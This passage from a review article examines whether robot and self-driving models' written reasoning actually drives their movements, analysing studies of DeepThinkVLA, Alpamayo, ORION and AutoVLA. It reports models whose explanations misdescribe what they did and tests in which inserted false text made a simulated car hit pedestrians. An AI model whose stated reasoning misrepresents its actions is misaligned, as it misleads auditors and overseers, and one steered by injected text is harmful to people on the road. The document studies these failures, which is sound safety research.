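| Next movement of the hand | +4.1 points |
| Current subtask | −0.6 points |
| Plan | −0.8 points |
| Explanation of the reasoning | −1.0 points |
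| Goal | −1.2 points |
| All kinds together | +8.2 points |

The small losses may be noise, but only descriptions of the arm's motion helped by themselves. Goals, plans and explanations, which are what a person wants when asking a robot "why did you do that?", did not, although explanations added a little when combined with descriptions of movement. A developer who kept only the most useful text would have a robot that could report moving "left and down a bit" but could not explain why.

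Chen and colleagues offer a hint about how training can leave a robot's words and movements disconnected. They compared two ways of using reasoning text to train a robot that writes none while acting. Training the network on the text first and the movements afterwards raised success on LIBERO-90 by 5.4 points, while training it on both at once, in separate examples, raised it by only 1.9. They suspect that in the second case the network learned to write and to move with largely separate sets of parameters. Such a network could describe a scene very well and move an arm quite well, with little connection between the two.

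The researchers have a plausible explanation for why their robot needed to write out its reasoning on a physical arm but not in the LIBERO-90 simulation. The reasoning for any one simulated task barely varies, so the network can memorise it, whereas the recordings for the physical arm covered thousands of tasks.

Reasoning dropout has a drawback for anyone who wants an explanation, and success rates don't measure it. A developer could turn on ERVLA's switch to give a customer something to read. But the network has been trained extensively to move without that text, which amounts to training the bypass path.

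### Rewarding success

Yin and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion. They think text fails to guide an arm because of how the arm was trained, and that a different kind of training can fix this.

Most reasoning VLAs learn by imitation, and a network can learn to reproduce both the recorded movements and the text that goes with them without connecting the two. Yin and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning. The arm makes several attempts at the same task in simulation, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, plus a small amount for laying out the text correctly. Leaving out that small amount, the training signal is:

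credit = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four attempts succeed, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets a credit of +1 and each failure gets −1. Training then makes all the words and movements in the successful attempts more likely, and all those in the failed attempts less likely.

The reward does not depend on whether the text is true. If an arm writes that the butter is on the left, reaches to the right and succeeds, training makes the false sentence more likely along with the movement. Over many attempts, training should still favour good text if the text already has some influence on the arm's movements, because attempts with good text will then succeed more often. Training will also strengthen that influence. If the text has no influence, attempts with good and bad text succeed equally often,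 so the reward favours neither.

To see whether the reward had made a difference, Yin and colleagues changed the simulated arm's joint limits so that it had to reach the same goals with different movements. In some runs, they also replaced the text with placeholders.

| Model | Normal limits | Changed limits | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, no reasoning | 85.5% | 53.9% | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA, imitation only | 96.8% | 64.8% | 32.0 |
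| The same, with placeholders | 96.4% | 60.5% | 35.9 |
| DeepThinkVLA, with reward | 97.0% | 72.6% | 24.4 |
| The same, with placeholders | 96.5% | 68.8% | 27.7 |

Yin and colleagues found that the model trained only by imitation lost 32.0 points, almost exactly as many as π0-FAST lost with no reasoning. They conclude that the imitation-trained model's text was "fake reasoning" with no causal influence on the arm. After the reward stage, the model lost 24.4 points with its text and 27.7 without it, which they take as a sign that the text had begun to influence the arm.

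The paper's own figures don't support this very well. With the changed limits, replacing the text with placeholders lowered the imitation-only model's success by 4.3 points, from 64.8% to 60.5%, and the rewarded model's by 3.8 points. By this measure, the text mattered about as much before the reward stage as after it. The reward stage raised success by 8.3 points even when both models had only placeholders, so most of the improvement came from something other than the text, apparently from the arm becoming better at moving.

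The similar drops of 31.6 and 32.0 points are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the two models may have lost performance for different reasons. π0-FAST started and finished 11 points lower than DeepThinkVLA, and it not only writes no text but also produces movements differently.

Another of their comparisons better supports using reasoning text only in training. They trained a version of DeepThinkVLA with the reward stage but without any reasoning text, and it succeeded in 93.8% of the normal tasks, compared with 97.0% for the full model. The full model still succeeded in 96.5% when placeholders replaced its text. Most of the 3.2-point benefit therefore came from training with the text, and only half a point depended on having it while the arm moved. Since the reasoning also makes each decision take eight times as long, a developer might well switch it off.

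The general idea is still reasonable, because a network is unlikely to learn to use its own text unless doing so improves its results, and imitation doesn't guarantee that. ReasoningVLA, which learned only from demonstrations, shows how badly this can go even when the text contains the answer to the question. But the case for reward training doesn't yet rest on a controlled experiment with a large effect, unlike the case that language matters when the image leaves the task open. The evidence for both also comes from simulation. Yin and colleagues did run DeepThinkVLA on a physical two-armed robot, where it succeeded in 45% of 60 trials, but they left out the reward stage because learning by trial and error would have been unsafe.

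The object-name swap could settle whether rewarding success ties the text to the movement. Researchers could run it on DeepThinkVLA before and after the reward stage, on tasks where the image alone doesn't show what to do. If the reward does tie the two together, wrong names should cause more failures after that stage than before it, and correct names should prevent more of the failures that a wrong instruction would otherwise cause.

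## Self-driving models: does the car do what it says?

Researchers have compared written reasoning with motion more often in driving models than in any other kind of robot. A driving model outputs a planned path, so researchers can replay recorded drives and compare the model's text with its path in thousands of scenes without putting a car on the road. Several developers have also published their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so outsiders can run the tests.

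### From cameras to text to path

Much of this testing has used Alpamayo, a family of models from the chip company NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a summary of the family, lists three generations. Alpamayo 1 (originally called Alpamayo-R1) and Alpamayo 1.5 have about 10 billion parameters each, and Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August 2026, has 34 billion. They run in data centres, where developers use them to train smaller models for cars. All three work in the same way:

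1. A vision-language model receives video from several cameras and the ego history, which is the car's own recent speed and positions.
2. It writes a short explanation, which NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle because it is directly ahead."
3. A second network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten steps into 64 pairs of values for acceleration and curvature.
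4. Equations of motion turn these values into a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

The action expert has access to what the first network computed for the images and the ego history, as well as for the text. The text comes before the car's path and can influence it, but much of the information from the images and ego history can also reach the action expert without passing through the text.

AutoVLA (2025) uses a single network that generates the text and then the movement as one sequence of tokens, and it can skip the reasoning in simple scenes. ORION (2025) pairs a language model that reasons about the scene in text with a separate planner that generates the path. The planner receives the hidden state of a special planning token, not the text, much like the action network in ReasoningVLA.

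NVIDIA advertises Alpamayo's explanations as making driving decisions "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". To do that, the explanations would at least have to match what the car does.

### A training stage missing from the first release

NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes three stages of training. The network first learns to produce paths, then learns to imitate 700,000 driving clips that come with explanations. The last stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the network for text that another AI model grades as close to a reference explanation, for a safe and smooth path close to the human driver's, and for agreement between text and path. To score agreement, fixed rules sort the path into basic actions such as "gentle decelerate". The reward is 1 if these match the text in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. The paper reports that reinforcement learning improved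 agreement by 37%.

The downloadable version of Alpamayo 1 never went through that last stage, according to *Alpamayo 1*, the notes NVIDIA published with the model's code. The 37% improvement therefore doesn't apply to this version, and any bad results from it don't count against the full training method. NVIDIA did use reinforcement learning on Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2 Super.

The explanations in the training data follow stricter rules than usual. An annotator, either a person or an AI model such as GPT-5, sees the two seconds before a decision and the six seconds after it. The annotator picks the decision from a fixed list and may cite only causes that were visible beforehand and mattered to the decision. This excludes remarks like "it is sunny", which *Alpamayo-R1* criticises in older datasets. But the explanations are still an annotator's judgement of why a human driver acted, as they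 were for Kim and colleagues' car.

### A thousand unusual drives

Wagner and colleagues built the KITScenes LongTail dataset to test whether driving models follow their own reasoning. It contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany, 400 of them for testing. The scenes include roadworks, closed roads, accidents, snow, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Ordinary driving would make every model look coherent, because almost any sensible path along an empty straight road would agree with "carry on". Each scene has an instruction, such as "overtake truck driving on the right", and in some scenes the traffic makes the instruction impossible to follow.

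The researchers compare the text with the path on speed and steering, first for the initial three seconds and then for the last two. Speed has five possible labels, from strong deceleration to strong acceleration, and steering has another five. To label the text, a small language model converts each passage into a list of numbers, and a classifier picks the label whose list is most similar. To label the path, the researchers apply thresholds to its average acceleration and sideways displacement. A scene is fully coherent only if all four pairs of labels match.

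They checked the classifier on reworded labels, such as "speed up a little" for "accelerate slightly". It scored 0.95 on average across English, Spanish and Chinese, slightly better than the 0.93 of a much larger language model trained to judge answers about driving. Synonyms are therefore unlikely to explain low coherence. However, Alpamayo's explanations often aren't rewordings of a label, and the test didn't include phrases of that kind. For example, "keep distance to the lead vehicle" may mean braking or holding speed, depending on what that vehicle does.

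The researchers also scored the paths from 0 to 10. A path like the expert driver's earns 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed earns 7, a reasonable path that ignores the instruction earns 4, and a crash earns 0. Jerky or winding paths lose up to two points. In the table, the first four models are built for driving, the next three for robots in general, and the last three for general use.

| Model | Fully coherent scenes | Score of its own path | Score of its stated actions |
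|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 2.15 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 3.57 | 3.89 |

In half the scenes, even the most coherent model failed to carry out at least one of its stated actions. Alpamayo 2 Super planned the best paths but was fully coherent in only 14% of scenes, so good driving and coherence are different abilities. The three general-purpose models did no better overall when they reasoned in Spanish or Chinese, with coherence rates between 21% and 42%.

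The 14% makes Alpamayo 2 Super look worse than it is, because it counts only scenes where all four actions matched. Individual actions matched 56% of the time. If the matches were independent, all four would occur together in only about 10% of scenes (0.56⁴).

Cosmos-Reason2's 50% may overstate how coherent it is. Wagner and colleagues found that it often copied the car's past path instead of planning a new one, and in those cases they substituted a straight path at constant speed. Text such as "maintain the current speed" and "steer straight" automatically matches that substitute. Molmo2-ER also often copied the past path but was coherent in only 3% of scenes, so copying doesn't guarantee a good score.

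### Letting the stated action drive the car

If the text and the path disagree, either one could be the better plan. To find out which, Wagner and colleagues used a simple motion model to turn the stated actions into a path. The model treats the car as a bicycle, with one front and one back wheel, and gives each action a fixed size. Below 60 km/h, for example, "decelerate slightly" means braking at about 1.3 metres per second squared, and "steer slightly to the left" means aiming about a metre to the left. The camera images can affect this path only through the stated actions, so the setup is close to the fully mediated design that Foutter and colleagues describe.

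Planning improved for eight of the ten models and got worse for both Alpamayo models (last column of the table). Leaving out ties, the stated actions beat the model's own path in 86% of disagreements for AutoVLA, but in only 38% for Alpamayo 2 Super. The gains for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs, so it is safer to say that only six models clearly improved.

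The comparison is a little unfair to Alpamayo's text. When the researchers put the expert drivers' actions through the motion model, the score was only 5.93, because a few fixed commands can't reproduce a skilled driver's path. Alpamayo's text could describe the actions in its path exactly and still score lower, because the conversion loses detail. A fairer test would convert Alpamayo's own path into the same commands and run those through the motion model.

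### Hiding or scrambling the text

Wagner and colleagues also tested whether the models plan worse without their text. They hid the text from the action expert in the two Alpamayo models and stopped AutoVLA from writing any. All three models' planning scores rose slightly, by 0.04 to 0.16 points. For OneVL, whose text isn't used to plan its path, they removed the hidden reasoning instead, and its score fell by 0.06.

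The researchers then made the Alpamayo models choose words more randomly until their explanations became nonsense. One explanation begins "Slow for the" and then turns into fragments of code and several languages. The text's coherence fell much more than the planning score did, so the models still produced mostly sensible paths. The researchers suspect that the action expert relies mostly on the camera images.

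This is good evidence that Alpamayo can drive well without its text. It is weaker evidence about individual paths, since an average can hide many changes, as it did for Karnik and colleagues' robot arm. The text can also have some effect, since Nguyen and colleagues changed Alpamayo 1.5's planned speed by inserting sentences.

Training on explanations may still have improved the driving. *Alpamayo-R1* compared two small models in difficult scenes, one trained to write explanations and one trained on paths alone. The best of six predicted paths was an average of 0.87 metres from the human driver's path for the first model and 0.99 metres for the second. Together with the masking results, this suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning to write the explanations, as it did for Chen and colleagues' simulated arm. But the masking study used a different version of Alpamayo and different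 scenes, so this remains a guess.

### A good planner behind a bad decoder?

Wagner and colleagues attribute most of the incoherence to bad decoders. They argue that in eight of the ten models, the text describes sound actions but the decoder, which generates the path, fails to follow them. They think Alpamayo has the opposite problem, a good decoder and a worse planner, so it is arguably better that its path doesn't follow its text.

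"Decoder" is a loose term for six of the eight models, because these robot and general-purpose models have no separate part for producing paths. They respond to a prompt by choosing commands from a list and then writing out 25 pairs of coordinates. Language models have presumably been trained far more on phrases like "decelerate slightly" than on a car's future position every fifth of a second. The result for these six may reflect little more than this difference in training. AutoVLA and OneVL are more interesting because their developers trained them to produce paths.

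The researchers also conclude that written reasoning is "a more trustworthy audit surface than commonly assumed". That depends on what the auditor wants to know. The text from these eight models is often better than the path as advice about what the car should do, but it is wrong as an account of what the car did. An accident investigator who reads "decelerate" in the log of a car that held its speed will think the car was more careful than it was. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that hidden computation comes before the written reasoning and may differ from it, so their claims mostly concern coherence.

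### An audit of 300 explanations

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) examined the downloadable Alpamayo 1, the version trained without reinforcement learning. They ran it three times on each of 100 clips, changing only the random seed. They searched the 300 explanations for keywords and compared them with the planned paths and with automatic labels of nearby vehicles and people.

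The paper reports an overall fidelity of 42.5%, which is the average of 35.3% for the objects in the text and 49.6% for whether the path carries out the stated action. It describes the overall figure as the text matching the scene less than half the time, which isn't quite accurate because only the object score concerns the scene.

The object score is itself severe:

object score = objects both mentioned and present ÷ objects that are either mentioned or relevant

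If there is a car ahead, another in the next lane and a person on the pavement, the text "Slow down because the lead vehicle is braking" scores 33% because it mentions only one of the three, although it may be true. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo to mention only what affects the decision, so this formula penalises the model for doing what it was trained to do.

The same problem affects the 94 explanations that the audit counts as missing a pedestrian. The audit treats pedestrians as relevant if they are within 30 metres ahead or behind and 15 metres to either side. Some of these omissions may be dangerous, but the count doesn't distinguish someone stepping off the kerb from someone walking away behind the car. The labels confirmed 98.1% of mentions of vehicles ahead but only 75.4% of mentions of crossing traffic, and these rates are a better guide to whether the explanations were grounded.

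The audit's other main figure is an average consistency of 48.3% between reasoning and action. Explanations that mentioned keeping the lane or nudging sideways always matched the path. Those that announced slowing down matched 69.0% of the time, and those that announced a stop 62.1%. All four rates are above the average, so something else must have lowered it, perhaps explanations in which the keyword search found no action. The rates for individual actions are more useful, and they suggest that Alpamayo 1's text is much less reliable about braking than about steering. This is a serious weakness because the safety of a pedestrian in front of the car depends mostly on braking.

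### Changed words as a warning

An explanation might still be a useful warning sign if it tends to change when the path goes wrong. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested this by degrading Alpamayo R1's camera images in 1,996 scenes. They added four levels of noise and two of artificial fog, and made the images darker or brighter. They then compared the resulting text and path with those from the clean images, using the same random seed.

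The text changed in about a third of the 15,968 comparisons. When it did, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, 5.3 times the 4.1 metres it moved when the text stayed the same. In one example, the sentence about keeping distance to the lead vehicle became an equally confident-sounding one, "Keep lane to continue driving since no critical agent needs attention".

Each distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences at all 64 points of the path, so it is larger than the typical difference at one point. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, gives a typical difference per point of about 2.7 metres when the text changed and 0.5 metres when it didn't. The ratio between the distances is still 5.3.

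Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated any change in the text as an alarm, and counted a path as unsafe if it moved by more than 5 metres on the same combined measure (about 0.6 metres per point). When the alarm went off, the path was unsafe 83% of the time, but the alarm missed 35% of the unsafe paths. With the mildest camera noise, it caught 79% of the unsafe paths and gave a false alarm on 4% of the safe ones. It did worst with the heaviest noise, catching 63% and giving a false alarm on 27%.

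This could all happen without the text influencing the path, because noise in the images can disturb both. If the network loses track of the car ahead, it may output "Keep lane" and separately produce a path that continues at speed. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link correlational. In dark images, the text changed 39% of the time, but the path's average distance from the human driver's grew by only 0.05 metres, which is hard to explain if the path closely follows the text.

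Priyadershi and Frtunikj also found that paths were 11.8% more accurate when the model wrote its full explanation than when the researchers cut the explanation off after one token. This seems to conflict with Wagner and colleagues' finding that hiding the text slightly helped Alpamayo 1.5. Cutting off the text may have confused the model, and the two studies used different scenes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that filler text of the same length would have made a better comparison.

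A real car couldn't use this alarm as it stands, because a car in fog has no clean image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest watching instead for sudden changes in the text from one moment to the next. But the text also changes by chance. In 88 of the 100 clips in the audit, Mayumu and colleagues got different explanations of the same scene just by changing the random seed. They also blurred and partly covered the front camera's images, and in 14.3% of those tests the path changed while the explanation stayed exactly the same, so an alarm based on the text would miss those cases.

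### How much depends on the labels

Researchers use numerical thresholds to decide whether a car did what its text announced, but the thresholds differ between studies. Mayumu and colleagues count a car as slowing down if it brakes at more than 1.0 metre per second squared. Wagner and colleagues use 0.6 at average speeds up to 60 km/h and 1.2 above that. A car that announces it is slowing and brakes at 0.8 in town is therefore coherent by Wagner's threshold but not by Mayumu's. If it brakes at 1.1 on a motorway, it is coherent by Mayumu's threshold but not by Wagner's.

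The audit counts a plan as a stop only if the planned speed falls below half a metre per second within the 6.4 seconds the path covers. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, would still be doing about 15 km/h at the end of that time. If its text announced a stop for a distant red light, this would count as a mismatch even though the car was braking as it should.

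Steering labels may matter even more for Alpamayo. Wagner and colleagues measure how far the car ends up from a straight line in its original direction, and 0.6 metres counts as "steer left" or "steer right". At 100 km/h, a car following a gentle motorway bend with a radius of two kilometres is about 1.7 metres from that line after three seconds. If Alpamayo's text reads "keep lane" and the classifier treats this as "steer straight", the scene is counted as incoherent even though the car kept its lane. The audit, by contrast, found that "keep lane" matched the path every time. The general-purpose models are less affected because their prompt lists the permitted steering commands.

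Alpamayo's wording may be harder to classify. When the researchers also accepted the classifier's second choice of label, the share of matching actions rose from 56% to 67% for Alpamayo 2 Super, but only from 73% to 76% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reinforcement learning could add to the mismatch. If NVIDIA trained the newer Alpamayo models with the agreement reward from its paper, they learned to meet NVIDIA's rules for agreement, which may give different results from Wagner and colleagues' thresholds.

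Researchers can avoid much of this by comparing one path with another, as in the masking test, because then no one has to decide how to label a sentence.

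## Self-driving models: does changing the words change the path?

If changing only a driving model's text changes its path, the text must have some influence on the path. Several groups tested this in 2025 and 2026, and their results for one model, Alpamayo 1.5, seem at first to conflict. In one study, the model braked on an empty street because the researchers had inserted a sentence about a pedestrian. In another, the model itself generated text calling for a stop in nearly every case, but the distance it planned to travel hardly changed.

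### Leaving out the reasoning, the images or the past

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) built a training dataset called DriveMind from about 50,000 moments in nuPlan, a large collection of recorded real drives. For each moment, a model receives camera images, the car's past motion and a navigation goal. It learns to produce an explanation and then the path that the human driver took. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the driver's future path and told it to write as if it were predicting, so the explanations fit the path by design.

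The researchers then trained several copies of a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, leaving out something different each time. In the table, the first score compares the planned path with the human driver's, and the second comes from letting the model drive in simulation. Both scores cover three seconds and have a maximum of 100.

| What the model had | Match with the driver | Driving in simulation | Collisions |
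|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.56 | 92.38 | 2.15% |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 2.55% |
| No reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 2.45% |
| No past positions | 82.82 | 87.93 | 5.09% |
| No ego history or navigation goal | 54.56 | 79.19 | 6.58% |

The copy with no reasoning and no images drove about as well as the complete model. The copies in the last two rows did much worse, even though they still had the images and wrote explanations. Song and colleagues propose that these models plan mostly by extending the car's recent motion, and that the reasoning is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator". They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

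Manalu and colleagues also criticize this study for comparing separately trained models, but the current version of the DriveMind paper includes a test that edits one model's text. Song and colleagues replaced the decision in the complete model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model plan a path. Its score against the human driver's path went from 92.56 to 92.39. The score should have dropped much further if the path had followed the substituted decision.

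In another test, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a car that had been merging left appeared to have been merging right. The planned path switched sides too, but in every output they inspected, the text still gave correct reasons for the original direction. They also added a false sideways speed equal to a tenth of the car's forward speed. This moved the end of the path by 5.89 metres on average, about twice as far as the car would have drifted at that sideways speed.

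It is less clear how far the hypothesis extends beyond these models. A model without cameras can score 93 on this benchmark, so the benchmark hardly requires a model to perceive the scene, let alone reason about it. Most cars simply continue their current motion over three seconds. Song and colleagues make a similar criticism of driving benchmarks. Their main comparison also lacks a model trained with neither reasoning nor ego history, which would show whether reasoning helps once the ego-history shortcut is removed.

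Reinforcement learning didn't help Song and colleagues' model, though Yin and colleagues had hoped that rewarding success would tie a robot arm's text to its movements. After Song and colleagues rewarded their complete model for accurate positions and speeds, its score fell slightly, to 92.25. This was one attempt, with 1,000 training examples, on a task where the model could already get most of the reward from its ego history.

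### ORION and the word "depicts"

Nguyen and colleagues, who work at Uber, tested models that other developers had trained and released. They ran the tests in CARLA, a driving simulator that also generated the training data for one of the models, ORION, so the test images looked like the ones ORION was trained on. ORION writes three answers before it plans a path: a description of the scene, a list of important objects, and a driving decision.

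ORION did very well on the usual measure of coherence. Its text agreed with its driving 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scenario and the distance to the obstacle or junction. Nguyen and colleagues then put the car on an empty street and replaced all three answers. The table shows how this changed the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds.

| Inserted text | Change in planned distance |
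|---|---|
| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same words in random order | −0.42 m |
| "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "depicts", three times | +0.23 m |
| "depicts", 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The traffic light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |

The text clearly affected the path, but its meaning didn't. Texts that called for a stop made the car plan to go further. When the car drove with the pedestrian text in place, it averaged 8.2 metres per second, compared with 6.5 normally. ORION's own "braking" text had recommended keeping the same speed because the road was clear.

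The researchers tried "depicts" because the word appeared in every text ORION wrote on this route, usually in a phrase like "the scene depicts an urban street". They think the model learned an arbitrary association between such patterns and speed. Because ORION's planner works from a hidden state, an unusual text could shift that state in a way that happens to make the planner choose a lower speed.

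This is the clearest case so far of an explanation that matches an action without causing it. In ordinary driving, ORION's text and path agree because both depend on the same images.

### Imaginary obstacles and real ones

Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern in Alpamayo 1.5, whose text often didn't match its driving. As it approached a stopped car in its lane, the two matched over only 13% of the stretch from 20 to 10 metres away, compared with 92% for ORION. Much of the mismatch was a matter of timing, because Alpamayo had already slowed down.

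However, when the researchers inserted new text on the empty street, the planned distance changed in the direction the text implied. "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened the distance planned over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and a similar sentence about a stationary car shortened it by 0.39 metres. A sentence telling the car to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. The pattern was the same on a second empty route.

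These changes are small for a sentence that should make the car stop. Travelling 0.39 metres less in two seconds equals braking at about 0.2 metres per second squared, which a passenger would hardly feel. The effect was much larger when the researchers kept the sentence in place and let the car drive. With the stationary-car sentence, the car was 2.1 metres behind its normal position after two seconds and 20.1 metres behind after 5.9 seconds. One likely reason is that each slightly slower plan lowers the speed recorded in the ego history, and the next plan starts from that lower speed.

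The model's own text also seemed to keep the car from finishing a route. On the second route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced this text with the sentence about accelerating on a clear road, the car finished the route every time. This result is better evidence than the one with the imaginary pedestrian that the text affects driving in normal use, because the researchers replaced text the model had written itself.

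They then put actual obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text stating that the road was clear. Without this text, the car stopped every time.

| Obstacle | Trials in which the car hit it |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the text can override the cameras when an obstacle is visually minor but not when it dominates the view. Four trials per row are too few to show a difference between the two pedestrian positions, but the four-to-none split between the kerbside pedestrian and the car would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

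The crashes show that when a car's text helps control it, as many people would like a robot's explanation to do, wrong text can make the car hit someone. False statements about the road don't reliably affect ORION, which protects it from this error but also means that its explanations don't account for its driving.

The older Alpamayo R1 responded in the same directions but much more weakly. The two stop sentences shortened its planned distance by only 4 and 7 centimetres. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo 1.5's stronger response to the reinforcement learning it received, part of which was meant to align its text and actions. That is plausible, but they also note that the newer model has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

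### The same question on real footage

The CARLA graphics were unfamiliar to both Alpamayo models, which were trained on real-world driving. Manalu and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST, avoided this problem by testing the models on 349 recorded driving events in the format they were built for. They also tested AutoVLA on these events, and tested both AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from another dataset, DriveLM.

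The table shows their results as percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase. The first three models drove the recorded events, and ORION drove the DriveLM scenes.

| Edit to the text | Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo R1 | AutoVLA | ORION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.2% | 6.8% | 25.9% | 7.4% |
| Filler | 3.0% | 0.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Swap | 14.5% | 2.2% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
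| Negate | 18.3% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| Mistake | 19.5% | 14.9% | 10.1% | −0.7% |

Alpamayo 1.5 is the only model that responded to all three changes of meaning. These edits moved its path by an average of 0.48 to 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres for blanking the cameras. Deleting the text moved the path barely more than paraphrasing it did.

AutoVLA and ORION were more sensitive to losing their text than to most changes in its meaning, which suggests disruption rather than comprehension. For ORION, this agrees with the "depicts" experiment. But Manalu and colleagues didn't edit the same amount of text in each model. Alpamayo writes a single sentence, and they replaced all of it. In AutoVLA, they edited only the block that justifies the action. In ORION, they edited the justification after the recommended action but left the recommendation in place. This difference may explain some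 of the contrast between the models.

### Going the way the text says

Manalu and colleagues also checked the unedited texts. For scenes in which a model's text included a planned move to the left or right, they compared that direction with the side its path ended on. The two matched in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) for AutoVLA, but in only 71 of 155 (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. The typical endpoints of "left" and "right" paths were 7.06 metres apart for AutoVLA and one centimetre apart for Alpamayo 1.5.

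Part of the gap probably comes from the type of manoeuvre. In the published examples, Alpamayo's sideways moves are nudges, such as moving right to pass a stopped truck. A car can nudge right, return to the middle of its lane and then follow a bend to the left within the 6.4 seconds of its path, and the test would count its endpoint as a mismatch with the text. Endpoints seven metres apart look more like turns at junctions, which the test handles well. Mayumu and colleagues used a different rule and found that the nudges announced by the original Alpamayo always matched its path.

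The bend can't explain every mismatch. In one recorded scene, Alpamayo 1.5 generated text saying it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. When Manalu and colleagues erased the truck from the images, the text changed to a nudge left because of a different vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Across all their edited scenes, the text stopped mentioning the erased object, so it did depend on the images. However, the new path didn't always match the new decision.

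AutoVLA's 93% and the 29% that Wagner and colleagues reported for its full coherence measure different things. Manalu and colleagues checked only whether AutoVLA went left or right, and only when its text had committed to one of them, so random guessing would score about 50%. Full coherence requires four matches, each with five possible labels. If each label matched 73% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match in about 28% of scenes. AutoVLA can therefore be reliable about which way it is turning and still often fail the full-coherence test.

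Wagner and colleagues also used unusual scenes, whereas DriveLM's recordings come from the same source as some of AutoVLA's training data. On the recorded events from the other dataset, AutoVLA still went in the direction it had announced in 66 of 74 scenes. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left can produce both the word "left" and a path to the left. Changing the meaning of its justification had little effect on its path, so a common cause such as this instruction best explains most of its 93%.

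### A hazard in the network but not in the braking

Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, looked for where a reason to stop gets lost. They tested Alpamayo 1.5 on pairs of CARLA scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle was in the lane. In the scenes with an obstacle, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it.

A car can fail to stop because its network has no information about the obstacle, because it can't produce a path that brakes hard enough, or because the information has too little influence on the path. To check the first possibility, the researchers trained a probe on the hidden states for the images. The probe distinguished scenes with an obstacle from empty ones with a score of 0.998, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the same experiment, the model produced paths that ran into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12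 metres away. When the obstacle was 8 metres away, the car usually braked, but too late.

They then changed one input at a time in 120 clips of real driving. Removing the ego history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping in the reasoning from another clip changed it least. The cameras had much more influence on steering. In 120 clips of unusual events, such as roadworks and dense crowds of pedestrians, the ego history had about 12 times as much influence on forward motion as the cameras did.

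One test in this paper placed a stopped car 8 metres ahead. The share of Alpamayo's texts that included a need to stop rose from 10.4% when the car faced along the lane to 99.0% when it was turned sideways across the lane, but the distance Alpamayo planned to travel increased by 0.41 metres.

This is weaker evidence of a complete disconnect between the words and the braking than the percentages suggest. The image changed along with the text, as Cercola and colleagues acknowledge, so the test doesn't isolate the text's effect. There was also little room for improvement, because most of the paths already came nearly to a stop at that distance. And if the 8 metres were measured to the middle of the stopped car, turning it sideways moves its nearest edge more than a metre further away, which might justify travelling slightly further.

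They also examined 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead. The planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). Most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and the car didn't need to brake for them, so a good driver's plans might not depend on the distance to them either.

The simulated drives are more convincing because the car had to brake and could see the result of each decision. In AlpaSim, which reconstructs scenes from recordings of real drives, the researchers made the vehicle ahead stop. In 24 scenes where only braking would prevent a collision, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 metres per second but still hit the stopped vehicle in 13.

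Other models may have the same problem. Senna, which chooses a driving action in words, chose to slow down or stop in 12% of scenes with an obstacle and in 12% of the matching scenes without one. Yet it often described the stopped vehicle correctly.

### Making the car brake without retraining it

To find out whether Alpamayo 1.5 could produce a safe path at all, Cercola and colleagues added a correction to its action expert, the network that generates paths. After each refinement step, the correction nudges the unfinished path away from the obstacle:

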